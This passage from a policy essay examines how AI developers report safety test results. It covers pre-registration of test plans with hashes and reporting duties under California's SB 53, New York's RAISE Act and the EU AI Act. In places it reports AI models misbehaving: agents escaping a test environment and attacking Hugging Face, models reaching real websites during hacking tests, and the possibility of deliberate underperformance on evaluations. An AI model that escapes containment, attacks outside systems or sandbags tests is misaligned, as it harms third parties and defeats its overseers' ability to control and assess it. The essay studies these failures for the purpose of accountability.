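A plan can also prevent an average from hiding a bad result in one category. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the harm categories, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule, then publishing results for each category. The invented developer in the first section sent 200 weapons requests. By the rule of three, even a perfect result would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1.5%, and a written plan would have shown this before the test. If the plan had also set a 5% limit on the failure rate for weapons, the team could not have ignored the actual rate of 11%.

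Developers could still start a test, see it going badly and abandon it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which concerns claims of discoveries by AI research agents, addresses this by giving the evaluator a fixed error budget. If a test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad system, someone who runs 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to report (1 − 0.95²⁰). With a total budget of 5% split evenly across the 20 tests, each could have only a 0.25% chance of a false pass. Each test would use up its share once started, even if the evaluator never finished it.

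### Proving that the plan came first

Outsiders need evidence that the developer wrote the plan before the test, but publishing a plan for a biology test in advance might reveal the questions. The developer can instead publish a hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the code. After the test, the developer publishes the plan or shows it only to an auditor, who computes the hash again and checks that it matches. If the plan is short and easy to guess, the developer adds random characters before computing the first hash, so that nobody can discover the plan by hashing every likely version.

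*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) shows that recording decision rules before a run takes little effort. For one series of tests, the researchers saved their rules in a repository that labels each version with a hash. They started the run 18 seconds later, and the log recorded which version the run used. For an earlier series, they drafted the rules during the run but before reading any results, and they disclosed this.

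A file format called PRML would let any evaluator do something similar. According to Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding request by PRML's developer, the evaluator records nine items, including the threshold, metric and dataset, and an independent service timestamps a hash of the record. The developer claims only that this proves the threshold came first, not that the result is right. PRML also can't yet link the plan to evidence from the run in a standard way, so a company could test a model privately, learn its score, register a threshold that the model would pass, and run the test again for the record.

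Hardly anyone uses PRML so far, but its developer has some evidence that it is needed. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, yet he could work out the decision rule in only 3 of its 29 published case studies. However, one assurance firm told him that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, which he considers the best objection he has heard. Clients who trust the firm that holds the plan may not need PRML's cryptography.

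Hashes alone wouldn't reveal omitted tests. A developer could register 20 plans in secret and later reveal only the ten that turned out well. Readers would need a public register of how many plans the developer had filed for each model, with an explanation for any it never revealed. The count alone would be useful, and it wouldn't help an attacker.

In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) propose using a blockchain to lock in an AI judge's score before the judge learns which model it is grading. This could reduce favouritism in grading, but it would not limit which tests a developer runs or reports.

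The strongest argument against binding plans is that testers learn things they could not have foreseen, as when Anthropic discovered that its models had reached real websites during hacking tests. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest registering an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, which the developer could revise with an explanation. This seems a sensible compromise, but a developer could easily register a threshold that is far too high, so outsiders would still have to judge whether it was reasonable.

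### Distortions that would survive

The table gives an assessment of what each proposal would expose if developers followed it faithfully.

| Distortion | STREAM | Audit cards | Evaluation Cards | AAL-2 audit | Advance commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden categories | No | No | If the developer published the breakdown | In sampled areas | If the plan names the categories |
| Chosen baselines | Human baselines only | No | Differences in setup | In sampled areas | Yes |
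| Omitted tests | Only variants of reported tests | No | No | In sampled areas | If a public register counts every plan |
| Version mismatch | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | If the plan names the version |
| Weak elicitation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Unstated thresholds | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

Weak elicitation is the hardest of these to expose. Even if a developer fully describes its prompts and tools, readers won't know how much better the model would have done with others. STREAM partly addresses this by asking for results under several conditions, including with and without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues had urged. An AAL-2 auditor could try harder than the developer did to elicit capabilities and could examine the model's internals for signs of deliberate underperformance, but even a higher score would be only a lower bound on what the model can do.

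These standards also cannot reveal a danger that neither the developer nor the auditor thought to test for. Audits offer the best chance of finding a danger the developer missed, because Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests instead of just checking the company's.

None of the proposals restricts what a developer emphasises. Anthropic could have met every standard in the table and still launched Claude Fable 5 with one composite score and the word "low". The plain summaries in Evaluation Cards would give readers an alternative, but most people will see the announcement first. Advance commitment could be extended to announcements by having the developer name, before testing began, the few results its announcement would report. It would then have to publish them whether or not they had improved.

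## What the law requires developers to report

The standards in the previous section are voluntary, but the law now requires some reporting. California's and the EU's rules are in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The two state laws require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The EU asks for much more detail, but most of that detail goes to a regulator and stays confidential.

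| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
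| Main document | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Confidential Model Report |
| Deadline | By release | By release | By release, with a short extension for some |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | The same | Only what national-security law requires |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, and the financial regulator for registration | European Commission |
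| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty would be $1 million (0.005% of revenue) under Californian law and $600 million (3%) under European law.

### What California makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Smaller developers need only give basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks.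 They can put all of this in a system card.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Many of the regressions described in earlier sections fall outside this definition. Anthropic went beyond SB 53's requirements when it reported that Mythos 5 handled long conversations about self-harm less well than its predecessor.

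Because of the deadline, a large developer that publishes its card weeks after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could now face a penalty if the model is above the computing threshold. Google would also find it harder to argue that an "experimental" release needs no card yet, because the act applies whenever a developer makes a model available to others for use. The act exempts sharing a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. This protects early access for outside testers, but a developer might try to claim that the exemption covers a public preview meant to collect feedback.

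The act still leaves developers most of their freedom over how they present results, because it requires only summaries. A developer that redacts a passage must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, but these rules don't cover a bad result that the developer never included in its summary. The Attorney General could argue that a summary without an important result does not comply, but the act doesn't define how complete a summary must be.

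Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The public can't obtain the summaries or the incident reports through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but in "anonymized and aggregated" form, so readers won't be able to tell whether one developer accounts for most of them.

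Employees are the people most likely to reveal that a developer omitted a test. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General that their employer has broken the act. Only the Attorney General can sue over the reporting duties, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. Legislators lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

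### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. She complained that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley.

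The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's wording almost exactly on transparency reports, redactions and misleading statements. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It has no section protecting whistleblowers.

The new office can also write rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it could, without new legislation, require developers to state which version they tested or how many prompts they used. A new university centre will help it review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's Attorney General has set up a unit to enforce the law.

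### The EU's Model Report

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the act in another way.

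Signatories to the Code's safety chapter give a Model Report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The report is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer submits an interim report first. The Model Report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and states the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are similar to the cutoffs that were missing from the system cards of spring 2025.

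The developer must also describe the versions it is putting on sale and report its evaluation results. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs, so the AI Office sees some answers the developer did not pick. Five samples are far too few to reveal a rare failure, but the office can ask for more.

The public may see little of what developers report to the regulator. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A developer could comply fully by giving the regulator a detailed 200-page report and publishing only a few reassuring paragraphs, although the regulator could compare the two.

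### Can a true statement break the law?

California and New York both forbid a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models". The ban also covers statements about how the developer manages that risk and, for large developers, whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Because the laws list "misleading" separately from "false", a true average or comparison could be illegal if it misleads. But both laws exempt statements made "in good faith" that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

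In the earlier invented example, a model's overall safe rate rose from 97% to 98% while its failures on nerve-agent requests rose tenfold. If the developer announced that the new model was "safer than its predecessor against misuse", many readers would assume that the claim covered nerve agents. If the developer had seen the breakdown, it would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable. If it had never looked, it could argue that it had acted in good faith, though a court might still think it unreasonable not to check the most dangerous category. Printing the breakdown in an appendix would strengthen the developer's defence.

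If the same announcement were about hate speech instead of nerve agents, it would break neither law, however misleading it was, because hate speech is not a catastrophic risk. The same applies to most of the flattering comparisons in earlier sections, such as o1's jailbreak results against GPT-4o's and Argon's sycophancy results.

New York came close to banning misleading omissions, which would have addressed selective reporting better. In January 2026, the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) described a prohibition on misleading "statements or omissions", but the final text covers only statements. Leaving out a bad result can still make the remaining statements misleading, but a developer that says nothing about a test faces much less legal risk under the ban.

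General consumer law may cover more than SB 53 does. California's Supreme Court held in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that the state's laws on unfair competition and false advertising cover true statements that are likely to deceive the public. Those laws aren't limited to catastrophic risk, and SB 53 leaves them in place. To use them, the state would have to show that a system card or launch announcement counts as a business practice or advertising, which is easier for an announcement that promotes a product.

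In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request. An average without its breakdown could be incomplete even if it misled no one, and good faith is a weaker defence because negligence is enough for a fine. But this provision applies to information given to the regulator, and the AI Act contains no general ban on misleading the public about a model's test results.

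### A stronger version released on a weaker version's tests

Suppose a large developer has a policy of adding safeguards to any model that scores at least 70% on a virology test. Its Standard model scores 60%, and the developer publishes a system card. Three months later, it launches a Pro version, which runs the same model eight times in parallel and chooses the best answer. Pro would score 75%, but nobody tests it. The developer writes that Standard's results are "a good proxy" for Pro's.

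In California, whether Pro needs a report depends first on whether it counts as a new or substantially modified model. The act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and Pro needed no extra training. The act also lets each large developer describe in its own framework how it decides which modifications require a new report. The developer probably doesn't have to publish a report for Pro if only retraining counts under its framework, but it should have published one by launch day if any large gain in ability counts.

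Even then, the report would only have to summarise the assessments the developer made under its framework. If the developer had promised in that framework to test every product, skipping Pro would itself be a violation. If it had made no such promise, the state's best argument would be that the phrase "a good proxy" was misleading. The developer could answer that it honestly expected a small difference.

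New York's wording gives the same answers for a launch after 1 January 2027, unless the new office writes a rule on the subject. The office could settle the question by listing extra computing power at the time of use as a substantial modification.

The EU's Code already does something like this. It lists an increase in inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer, as an example of a change that can require an updated Model Report. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The Code has lighter rules for models at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, but Pro would not qualify if it scored higher on the relevant benchmarks. A signatory would therefore very probably have to test Pro before launch and report the 75% to the AI Office, though the public might not see it.

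California's act counts later training as part of the model, so the state would have a slightly better case if the developer had instead made the stronger version through more training, as OpenAI did between the near-final and released versions of o1. But the act doesn't require the developer to name the checkpoint behind each result.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the suit against OpenAI

In the clearest dispute under SB 53 so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the act with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), which reports the allegation, that level triggers safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not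 appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model has both high cyber ability and the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for that long.

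OpenAI's staff may always have intended this reading, but an outsider checking the company's compliance had to learn what the rule meant from the same document that reported the model had passed. Stelling and colleagues had warned that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, as this dispute illustrates. In July, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, experts raised the same safeguard again, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

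California sued OpenAI over that attack on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, not SB 53. These broader laws suit the state's aims better, since SB 53's reporting rules offer only a civil penalty. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

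OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident. The case concerns what OpenAI told the public about its testing, so it could help establish when a developer's reassurance becomes deceptive, even though it doesn't focus on a system card.

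### Attempts to override the state laws

The state laws remain in force, although the federal government has spent a year trying to displace laws like them. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House followed with a framework in March, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a theory that federal rules already override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

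Congress could limit what states may require of developers. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft that would block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

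On 19 November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would keep more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, so Congress is less likely to pass a weak federal law that overrides strong state ones.

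### How prescriptive should the duties be?

SB 53 states that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, but it standardises little and mostly holds developers to frameworks they write themselves. This rewards vague promises, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise to test every version with ten attempts per task. A more prescriptive law would remove that reward by setting the same minimum for every developer.

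California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but not to list the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions and compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision. Under a strict standard, 64% of the changes were "silent", meaning that the account did not tell readers what had changed and in which direction. Under a lenient standard, which also accepts a vague mention, 30% were silent. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, 70% of these were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

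An AI model did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the study, settled the doubtful cases without a second human coder, so the exact rates are uncertain. Zhu's remedy, a marked-up copy of each revision, would take developers little work. Anthropic published such a copy for one revision, and it showed all five material changes. The law could require a marked-up copy every time, along with a list of the safety tests on which a new model did worse than its predecessor.

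The best argument against prescriptive reporting duties is that tests become outdated quickly. If California had written the leading biology benchmarks of 2024 into law, developers would now be reporting saturated scores, and some would treat those scores as all they had to report. Conflicting state rules also cost money. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that inconsistent requirements burden small businesses most. That objection is weaker for the risk summaries in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which only companies with revenue above $500 million have to publish.

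Stricter liability could also make developers say less. The LessWrong page *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. Large developers can't stay silent altogether because the report is mandatory, but a lawyer might well cut a candid paragraph about an uncertain result. The good-faith exemption reduces this risk but also makes misleading statements harder to punish.

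Requiring specific facts avoids much of this trouble. Whichever benchmarks are current, a developer can state the version it tested, the number of prompts and attempts, and every test it ran under its framework. These facts are also hard to phrase misleadingly. A regulator would still have to check them. Illinois has gone furthest toward such checks, with a law that adds independent audits from the start of 2027, as The Paypers reports.

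International commitments are much less demanding. In the voluntary Seoul commitments of May 2024, developers agreed only to consider outside evaluations as appropriate. A signatory could decide that outside testing was not appropriate for its next model without breaking the commitments.
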